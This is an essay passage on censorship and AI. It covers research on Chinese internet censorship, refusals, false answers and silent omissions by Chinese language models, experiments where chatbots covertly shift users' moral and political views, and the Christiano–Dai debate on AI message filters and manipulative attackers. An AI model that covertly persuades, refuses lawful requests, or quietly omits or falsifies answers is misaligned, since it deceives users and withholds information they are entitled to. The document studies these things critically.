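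The remaining layer is friction, which means making censored material take a little more time, money or trouble to reach. Software for getting round the firewall was easy to find and cost at most about $25 a month. The government sometimes cut off the cheaper services, for instance during the annual meeting of the national legislature, but it usually left them alone. Only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for such a service. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that friction is enough, because most people won't take even a little trouble to get something they don't much want.

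Roberts also worked with Gary King and Jennifer Pan to find out which posts the censors delete. They downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after they appeared, and later checked which had been deleted. Harsh criticism of the government often survived, while posts about protests and other gatherings tended to disappear, including posts that supported the government. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes sense for a dictatorship. Rulers learn from complaints which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing, but a complaint that helps people to organise can threaten the rulers themselves.

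Chinese censors may delete a post about a rally whichever side it takes, so the rule looks almost like a manner rule. It still matters a great deal to anyone with an unpopular moral view. A woman in Chengdu can post that a policy is cruel, and an official may read it, but she can't easily find out how many of her neighbours agree. Tam's account of British abolition suggests that people often need to know this before they act.

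Censors can also go too far too quickly. In September 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people in China used for ordinary photographs. Hobbs and Roberts show in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that such a block can increase access to forbidden information. People who wanted Instagram back got software to evade the firewall, and many then visited other banned sites for the first time, though they had never cared enough about those sites to get the software for them. A block works better on something people have never used, because they don't miss it.

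### An experiment with 1,800 students

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get free access to an uncensored internet. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to evade the firewall, and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable service for getting around it.

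Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some students to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two, they sent short quizzes that paid about $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. They sent the same material to some students without free access to check whether the encouragement changed opinions by itself. The encouragement made almost no difference to those students.

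Nearly half of the students in China who were given a tool to bypass internet censorship, without encouragement to use it, never activated it. Ignored messages alone don't explain this, since 86 per cent of the students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent used the censorship-bypassing tool to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary from a Stanford research centre.

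The newsletters had little effect on the encouraged students either, but the quizzes raised their reading of the *Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that they spent about 9 minutes on the site in the week of the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which the Chinese press barely mentioned, while students with access alone spent about 2. When the free subscription ended, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to renew it.

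Their beliefs changed too. They were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, and their trust in the central government was 21.3 per cent lower. They rated its economic and political performance more than a point lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, though no more likely to say they had joined a protest.

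The evidence that these students had learned the truth is mixed. In a 2018 draft, Chen and Yang report that the newly exposed students answered more questions correctly about censored events, and did as well as the others on events the Chinese press had covered. But they were too pessimistic about the stock market, expecting the Shanghai index to end 2017 at about 3,046 when it ended at 3,307. They also overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. They seem to have picked up some of a foreign newspaper's outlook along with the facts.

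### Why so few students looked

Fear is the obvious explanation for the students' lack of interest, so Chen and Yang checked for it. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half saw that statement mixed in with four harmless ones and reported only how many of the five they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought. Chen and Yang also knew the average number of harmless statements that students agreed with, which let them work out the hidden answer for the group:

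share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

By this method, 69.7 per cent did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9 per cent of those who answered directly, so very few students were hiding their distrust. A payment of $2.50 would also be unlikely to persuade someone who was seriously afraid.

Ignorance of the blocked sites doesn't explain it either, since newsletters describing them had little effect. Chen and Yang think the students mainly underestimated what the sites were worth. Suppose a student thinks foreign news is worth 2 points to her and reading it takes 3 points of effort. If it is really worth 5, she would gain by reading it, but she won't start, so she will never discover her mistake. A small payment gets her to try it once, and after that she keeps reading without being paid.

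Long restriction can therefore remove people's wish to look for outside information. In the American Economic Association's article, Yang, who grew up in China, describes a generation of students who have only known a blocked internet and find that it suits them well enough. Suppose the farming community's council unlocked the letter room after ten years and hardly anyone went in. The letters might be worthless, or ten years of filtering might have taught people that nothing outside was worth reading. The council might say that the members had freely chosen to keep their views, but unlocking the room is weak evidence that they are free to reconsider. The council would learn more by paying some members to read the letters for a month and seeing how many kept reading afterwards.

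The experiment doesn't prove that censorship caused the low demand. All the students had grown up behind the firewall, so there was no comparison group from an open country, and many people in open countries never read foreign news. Even paying American subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on the *Times* site. Chen and Yang accept that a temporary incentive might have lasting effects anywhere. They show more firmly that a lack of interest can be shallow enough for a few dollars to reverse it.

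We also can't infer from a sample of elite students how a retired miner or a farm worker would respond. The effects could have been larger because these students were better with technology and perhaps more curious than most people, or smaller because many knew more to begin with and came from families that had done well under the present system. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, although they did not differ noticeably from those who stayed.

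The experiment also cannot show what would happen if everyone had access. An informed student made her roommate only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about the same event correctly. Chen and Yang calculate from this that free access alone would not spread the news through the student population, but that access with encouragement for everybody would. The government would be very unlikely to allow the news to spread that way.

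### Refusals and omissions in Chinese language models

People in China now ask chatbots many of their questions, and the government has extended its censorship rules to these services. The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing them, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. From April to July 2025, the internet regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, during which several companies tightened their filters.

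In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. They asked most questions 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, one of the four, refused about 36 per cent of the time. The five American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

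Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or misleading. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another model's answer to a question about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet according to law.

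The Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least dated from before the Measures took effect. These results suggest that the gap came from the rules more than from the Chinese training text, which censors had already heavily cut, though Pan and Xu say they have not proved this.

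Liu and colleagues tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of the same requests set in another country. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

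Like the human censors, the models treated organising as more sensitive than criticism. Requests for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposition to the government raised it by 15. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in *support* of the government. But they also refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised it, although King, Pan and Roberts had found that such criticism was often left up on social media.

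The models could usually tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to. One likely explanation for their unnecessary refusals is that a company may be punished for an answer the regulator dislikes, but not for refusing a harmless request. Southern postmasters had the same reason to hold back a harmless newspaper.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. Pan and Xu point out that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they ask in order to learn and may not notice a gap. For example, a student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has no reason to look for software to get past the firewall.

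*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek's censorship persists across languages and passes to other models trained on its output. Chinese state media also appear in the text that Western companies use to train their models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained an American model on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80 per cent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's.

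American models also sometimes refuse requests to criticise foreign governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in Australia, where criticising a foreign ruler is legal. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent for five freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so the other companies could probably have avoided the refusals.

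## AI persuasion and proposals for insulated moral reflection

The Chinese chatbots that refused or dodged political questions kept information from their users. People who want to insulate moral reflection worry more about chatbots that argue for a position. Several research teams have measured how much a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's moral or political views.

### Chatbots that moved moral judgments

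In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the researchers told the chatbot to push the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them did so a third time about two weeks later.

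The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment, and was 4.7 two weeks later. It fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 where the chatbot pushed for leniency. Ratings of the other events barely moved. Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice it was trying to persuade them. This evidence is indirect, since people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them.

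The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an event an 8 on a bad day will probably rate it lower next time, whoever she has talked to. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found no drift within the session. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings of undiscussed events fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady. This narrowed the gap between the two, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's push from the effect of thinking about the teacher and the ruler for five minutes, which might make anyone's judgment less extreme.

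The chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral coach and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. But they also told it to be polite and to raise considerations that a thoughtful friend might raise, such as foreseeable harm or the pressure someone was under. The objectionable part is the hidden aim, which a rule about the manner of persuasion could forbid.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change how people reason about moral questions in general. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules nobody may break (deontology) and another that looked for the best overall result (utilitarianism). Each of the 124 participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots.

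To measure the change, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a better result overall, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten it would not, and both theories reject it. Let I be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the theories disagree, and C the share that she rejects when they agree. Then:

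utilitarian inclination: U = C − I

deontological inclination: D = I ÷ (1 − U)

If someone rejects nine of the ten harms that do no good overall and six of the ten that do good overall, then U = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

The rule-based chatbot raised D and left U roughly unchanged, and the other chatbot did the reverse. Both shifts lasted at least two weeks, although the rise in D partly faded. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered an answer without adopting a principle.

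In a second experiment, 274 Americans also gave their opinions on 11 policies that the chatbots had not tried to persuade them about. The rule-based chatbot made people think more in terms of rules, which was associated with less support for nearly every policy, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in rules worry more about doing wrong by acting than by leaving things as they are. Participants gave these opinions right after the dilemmas, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

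If it does last, it creates a problem for the farming community, because a filter for arguments about pigs would let through a conversation about runaway trams. A farmer who had spent an evening on such dilemmas might then be less willing to vote for any change to the farms, and nobody would suspect that the conversation was the cause.

A chatbot can influence people even when its makers don't want it to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that forbade the model to recommend anything or argue for any value. Others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from concern for others by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the shift had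 disappeared by the next task. The shift was in the same direction for all three models, and people who thought well of the model were no more affected than people who did not.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

The best evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

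The AI systems seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is encouraging for people who prefer rules about the manner of persuasion, since a community could require every persuader to write at human speed, whichever side they took.

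A speed limit would not make the messages true, however. The people in these conversations could hardly tell which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI models could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory among 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But when the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Such an instruction would help with a letter containing the false claim that pork causes blindness, but it would help less with a letter whose facts are all correct but whose moral conclusion is bad.

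A rule that makes AI identify itself might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. People probably still have a right to know whether they are talking to AI, but a council shouldn't assume that a label will make its members more careful.

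All of these experiments paid people to sit through a conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of his 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The chatbot moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open argument, Kalla thinks the usual experiments overstate the danger to democracy.

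Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that AI was changing minds on a large scale outside experiments and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving would not transform an election. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later.

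A community that shut itself away for ten years because of these results would be overreacting. But people who propose insulation are mostly thinking of much stronger systems, and the fading of persuasive effects may protect people less than it seems to. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader only has to become the adviser someone trusts most and bring that person back before the effect wears off, rather than convert them permanently in one conversation.

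### Influence that resembled a deliberative poll

Influence can also improve people's views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for telling good influence from bad without deciding which opinions are right. The organisers of these polls ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. They then give the citizens balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and ask for their views again. Many people who would object to a chatbot changing voters' minds would be happy for voters to change their minds in this way.

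The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals from a set of 65 used in four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting systems, climate and chatbot design. Nobody told the models to persuade. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the earlier poll. People who talked to the models about travel showed no such pattern.

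The match was only partial because, unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which a stranger with opposite politics is less likely to do. They also warn that a chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as a poll through a quite different process.

Still, the result complicates the case for keeping out all AI influence. If ordinary chatbots often move people in the direction that careful discussion with their fellow citizens would, a filter that blocks chatbots also blocks some of the benefit of that discussion. Much of the fear about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade people, but a model that someone consults to understand a tax proposal may be more like a good briefing paper.

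But agreement with a poll is only a limited point in a chatbot's favor, because a poll reflects the views of those who took part. A chatbot that shifted white Virginians' views exactly as their all-white debate of 1832 did would have met this kind of standard, yet it might have told them nothing about what slavery was like for enslaved people. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes lead people to better views than a poll would, and that marking it down would then be a mistake. One such case would be a model that persuaded people with an unwelcome argument that turned out to be right.

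### Christiano's plan to separate deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano published his proposal in 2021, several years before these experiments. He distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation means working out what we want, learning about the world and from one another, and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Deliberation leads people towards views they really believe, but when they compete, they move towards whichever views help them win. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, and he fears that this will change people's values in ways they never chose.

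Christiano's two imaginary rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. But he thinks this asks too much, since they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. Goldstein and Salib later made a similar objection to the long reflection. Christiano instead suggests that Alice and Bob have AI systems they can trust compete for them. The systems make money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe, while Alice and Bob think at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their systems to use what they have gained to pursue it.

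Christiano admits that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she doesn't, and because hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously helps her evaluate it. Mill would have agreed. But Bob also has a reason to mislead her, since she will act on what she comes to believe. They may even race to become cleverer than each other, though both would have preferred to change slowly.

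Christiano suggests Alice and Bob could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on to rule out some kinds of manipulation, but neither idea satisfies him. If they separate, they stop learning from each other. When they meet again, Alice can't be sure Bob hasn't decided to treat her as an enemy.

Separating the two activities would also remove a check on error. Suppose Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps making mistakes about plain facts. At present, communities that reason better would outcompete it. If AI systems protected its share of the world's resources whatever it believed, it could eventually spend a huge amount of those resources on a project that nobody would like. Christiano calls this scary, though on balance he still favours the separation.

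The cryptographer Wei Dai, whose comments had prompted much of Christiano's thinking about persuasion, was more worried. He suspected that very few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He thought our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Dai guessed that the future would lose more than half of its potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought the more easily avoided mistakes would do most of their damage when people used AI to make a bad view permanent, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

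The history of the American South gives each of them some support. White Southerners kept out criticism of slavery for 26 years, and slavery ended there only when they lost a war. But until then, slaveholders had prospered under competition because mills in Britain and the North kept buying their cotton. Competition works against beliefs that make people poor or weak, but a cruel belief can make its holders rich.

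### Wei Dai's question about filters

In a story about the near future that Christiano also wrote in 2021, automated systems read most of the narrator's messages before he does and tell him what effect each is meant to have. Dai asked what such a system could tell Christiano if a patient attacker had an AI talk to him in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believed some moral theory and started to spread it. In Dai's example, each message would look like one side of a normal conversation about right and wrong.

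Dai guessed that the filter could learn what he would be likely to write if uncorrupted, and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI system had corrupted him. But people sometimes change their minds by thinking or by talking to other uncorrupted people, so the filter would have to predict those changes too.

Suppose that Dai sincerely reaches a conclusion that Christiano's filter did not predict, and wants to tell Christiano about it. Dai's own AI system might warn him that the message would look suspicious, and that sending it would make the filter more likely to block him in the future. Many people in his position would not send it. Moral change would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. Errors in the filters could also become permanent, since nobody could tell a sincere proposal to improve them from an attempt to sabotage them.

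Christiano replied that he had in mind a different filter, which would judge a message by its likely effects rather than guess whether somebody had corrupted the sender. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker drafts a thousand letters and sends the one most likely to mislead the reader, a defender with equally good AI can make the same forecast about it. If the letter relies on a false claim, the filter can explain the mistake, and if it contains a threat, the filter can help the reader stick to his policy on threats.

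He supported this with a simple model. A man's AI system tries to act on X, the judgment the man would reach after ideal deliberation. It can observe only X′, the judgment he actually reaches, and uses it to form X″, its best guess at X. An attacker sends a message to distort X′. If the AI system has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't predict which way the message will push X″, because the system has already allowed for any effect the attacker could predict.

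For example, suppose both sides know that a certain letter will raise a farmer's confidence that pig farming is wrong from 10 to 60 per cent, whether or not it is wrong. The farmer's report of 60 per cent then gives his AI system no evidence about pig farming, so the system goes on acting as though the figure were 10. This stops the attacker from gaining control of the farmer's resources. But it doesn't restore the farmer's old opinion, so the system must still decide whether to hold the letter back or attach a warning.

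The model assumes that the defender knows what the attacker knows, and Christiano described a case where it doesn't. An attacker thinks of several messages that an honest person might naturally write, and always sends the one that most favours his theory. The defender can see that each message favours the theory, but it never sees the discarded ones, so it can't tell whether the attacker is selecting messages or whether honest discussion would reach the same conclusion. Christiano expected the defender to grow suspicious after several errors had all pointed the same way. He thought the difficulty could arise only where the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender does not, or where the defender has to defer to a process that includes other people.

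Dai was thinking of mistakes in philosophy, which neither the reader nor his AI system could detect unless somebody had first worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth. Matching the attacker's skill doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker only needs to know what will convince the reader, while the defender needs to know whether the argument should convince him.

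Part of Christiano's answer was to put off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. Meanwhile, people could tell their AI systems not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He was not confident that people would stop arguing on the internet for long enough.

### A slaveholder's son and the filter

Suppose a planter's family in Georgia in 1845 has a filter of the kind Dai described, and it has read every letter the family and their neighbours ever sent. The son goes north to college, reads abolitionist pamphlets and becomes convinced that slavery is a great evil. He writes to his sister that the family must free everyone on the plantation.

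Planters' sons hardly ever wrote such letters. A few slaveholders' children turned against slavery, as James Birney did, but the rarer sincere conversions are, the more each one looks like the work of an attacker. A real campaign was also trying to convert such families, and it had an office in New York and spent heavily on postage. So the filter flags the letter, and if the sister reads it at all, she reads it with a warning that someone has probably corrupted her brother, which her father would have told her without a filter.

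A filter of Christiano's kind would judge the letter by whether it brings the son's sister closer to what she would believe after ideal deliberation, not by whether the son was unusual. But Christiano concedes that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, so the filter's builders would have to estimate it. If they relied on the opinions of thoughtful white Georgians, the filter would treat abolition as a mistake. If the filter somehow embodied a better understanding of slavery than those Georgians had, it would deliver the letter, but it would already contain an answer to the question the family was supposed to be thinking about.

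The son's letter also fits the exception Christiano described. Perhaps the pamphlet that convinced him told the story of a woman who had escaped from a neighbouring plantation. She would have had knowledge of slavery that his family and their filter lacked. An instruction to ignore untrusted sources would have excluded her story, because white Georgians did not trust people who had escaped slavery. If Anderson is right that the powerful need to hear from the people they oppress, the testimony that could correct them will often come from someone they have instructed their filter to ignore.

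Some kinds of filter could still have helped the family. If the same post had brought a forged letter saying that the enslaved people were planning a massacre, a filter that detected the forgery might have saved lives. Detecting it would not have required any judgment about slavery.

### Ammann on blocking a change of values

Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written about how AI could affect human values, thinks that blocking legitimate changes of value does harm of its own, separate from the danger of manipulation. Her view counts against a guardian who might say that the sister has lost nothing because she values what she valued yesterday and nobody has manipulated her.

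People sometimes take up a pursuit because they hope to come to value something they don't yet value, as when a man goes to concerts to learn to love music. Ammann argues that a society that systematically or arbitrarily prevented this would restrict freedom by subjecting people to arbitrary power and by stopping them from shaping their own lives. She adds that people would reject such a society from behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which they design a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Someone who might turn out to be the planter's daughter, or a woman the planter enslaved, would have good reason to want the daughter to be free to change her mind.

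Ammann also uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how a society could do this harm by accident. What we value affects what we notice. Once we write our values down as a score or a list of criteria, we pay more attention to the things on the list and less to everything else, so we have fewer chances to discover that the list left something out. A school that judges students by their grades may stop noticing which of them are curious. A human recruiter might meet an odd candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities, but software that applies fixed criteria will reject the candidate, and the firm won't discover its mistake.

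The farming community would face this problem as soon as it told its filter what to protect. If the council listed honesty, thrift, kindness to neighbours and the autumn festival, the filter might protect all four well for ten years. But nothing on the list concerns animals, so the filter would have no basis for letting in a letter about pigs, and members would have fewer chances to notice the omission.

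One of Ammann's readers objected that our deepest values are the ones we should never want to change, and that what she calls value change is only a change in our views about how to realise them. This may describe the planter's son well. He could say that he had always valued justice but had never thought of applying it to the people in the fields. But he would still have needed the pamphlet to discover that it applied to them, so the objection does not justify a filter that blocks the pamphlet.

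Ammann thinks the exploitation of people's changeable values is currently the more obvious and immediate threat, and she does not conclude that communities should let everything in.

### Stronger persuaders and more thorough censors

Past censors feared persuaders who were about as clever as their audiences and had much less time than they did. David Walker wrote a pamphlet and relied on sailors to carry it south. An AI system could write to every household in Georgia, answer each reply within a second and keep doing so for years.

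An AI system could also get far more practice at persuasion than any human campaigner. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system, and train it on whatever changed their minds. Personal tailoring has added less than many people feared, and Simon reports that it made little difference in an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants. But that result applies to current models, and a system with ten years of information about someone might do much better.

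If AI systems become far better at arguing than their audiences, some of the case for open discussion weakens. Milton trusted truth to prevail in a free and open encounter, and Mill wanted people to hear each opinion from someone who believed it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI already made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, three times as many as when the researchers held it to human speed. A person can't weigh that many claims in a quarter of an hour, let alone answer them. No abolitionist had such an advantage over a planter, so the history of abolition can't show that people would be safe without protection from AI persuasion.

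AI would also make protective censorship far more effective. If Southern postmasters had caught 95 per cent of the 175,000 items that the American Anti-Slavery Society planned to mail in 1835, nearly 9,000 would still have got through. A filter that caught 99.99 per cent would have missed about 18. Postmasters were also supposed to leave sealed letters alone, and they could not hear private conversations. An AI assistant that handles someone's mail, news and conversations could examine all of them. It could also leave the argument out of its summary of a letter, and the reader would have no reason to suspect the omission.

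An AI filter could make a censor's mistakes more harmful, even if its makers meant well, by stopping the leaks that helped correct past errors such as Rome's bans on Copernicus and Beccaria. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that people who carefully try to make AI systems truthful will find it hard to avoid locking in their existing biases and assumptions.

Human censors also disagreed, and some postmasters, such as Alfred Huger, resisted pressure from their neighbours. Copies of a single AI filter would all make the same decision about the same letter. An author whom Rome had banned could look for a printer in a Protestant city. But if most communities bought their filters from the same few companies, a mistake in one product could block an argument in thousands of them at once.

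## How to tell protection from entrenchment

A farmer who wonders whether his community's filter protects him can't settle the matter by reading the blocked letters, because he never sees them. If someone smuggled him one, he would still judge it by the values it attacks. But he can find out who runs the filter, and whether anyone has ever appealed against a block and won. The history of censorship suggests seven questions he could ask without first deciding whether pig farming is wrong:

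1. Does the rule target the manner of persuasion or its conclusions?
2. Does the censor gain if the argument stays unheard?
3. Can the people harmed by current practice still speak?
4. Can people leave or opt out without a penalty?
5. Are the list of bans and the reasons for them public?
6. Does the rule expire unless someone renews it?
7. Has anyone ever reversed a ban on the merits?

English politicians were raising some of these points in the seventeenth century. The Licensing Act required printers to get approval before they published, and in April 1695 the House of Commons drew up eighteen reasons for not renewing it. One was that the act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons pointed out, in a sentence the clerk seems to have garbled, that if the Catholic king James II had kept his throne, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. Another was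 that the Stationers' Company, the London guild that helped enforce the act, had a monopoly on most classical authors. Scholars could not import better editions, so they had to buy the company's faulty ones at whatever price it asked.

Hiland Hall raised a version of the first question in his 1836 report on the Southern mails, which Gillman and colleagues reprint. He objected that a ban would let Congress sort packages by the sentiments in them rather than by their "bulk or form". A limit of ten letters a day per sender would restrict mail by bulk, and a clerk could apply it without opening an envelope.

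The question about opting out must ask whether people can do so without a penalty, because many censors offer exemptions that only the loyal can use. *The Roman Index of Forbidden Books*, a defence of the Index written under Pope Pius X, compares the Church's rules to a quarantine, which healthy people must obey along with the sick. It advises anyone with a good reason to read a banned book to ask humbly for permission, and explains that by asking, he declares that he shares the Church's standpoint. Someone who wanted the book because he had begun to doubt that standpoint could not honestly apply.

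A ban is reversed on the merits when somebody with authority accepts that it was a mistake, not when the book has merely become harmless. Pope Leo XIII dropped about a thousand titles from the Index, but according to the same defence, books come off the list when they have long ceased to be dangerous or have been forgotten, and dropping them did not mean giving up "an iota of the old principles". A council that released letters only after everyone had stopped caring about them would never learn from its errors.

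A censor whose decisions are never overturned is much more likely to be free from serious review than to be perfect. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the state's film censors in every reported case. The justices thought this illustrated a general danger. "Because the censor's business is to censor," Justice Brennan wrote, a board may care less than a court does about free expression.

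### Six restrictions compared

In the table below, the communist mail column describes the law that Corliss Lamont challenged, and the incitement column describes American law since *Brandenburg*.

| | Index | Southern mails | Comstock Act | Communist mail (*Lamont*) | Incitement rules | Chinese censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner or conclusions? | Mostly conclusions, sometimes authors | Conclusions | A subject, and in effect conclusions | Source and conclusions | Mostly manner | Conclusions and organising |
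| Does the censor gain? | Yes | Yes | Not obviously | Somewhat | Sometimes | Yes |
| Can those harmed speak? | Only beyond the Church's reach | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Alone, but rarely together |
| Exit without penalty? | No | No | No | On paper | No | With some effort |
| List and reasons public? | List yes, reasons rarely | Laws yes, seizures often not | Law yes, seizures partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly not |
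| Expires unless renewed? | No | No | No | No | No, but each case needs a fresh danger | No |
| Reversed on the merits? | Rarely and slowly | Hardly ever | After decades | Yes, within three years | Yes | Rarely |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a justified rule can fail some of the tests. Incitement rules, for example, rightly give people no way to opt out. If a man could opt out of the law against urging a mob to burn down a house, the law would not protect the family inside, who never agreed to take the risk. The rules also have no expiry date, though prosecutors must show an imminent danger each time they use them.

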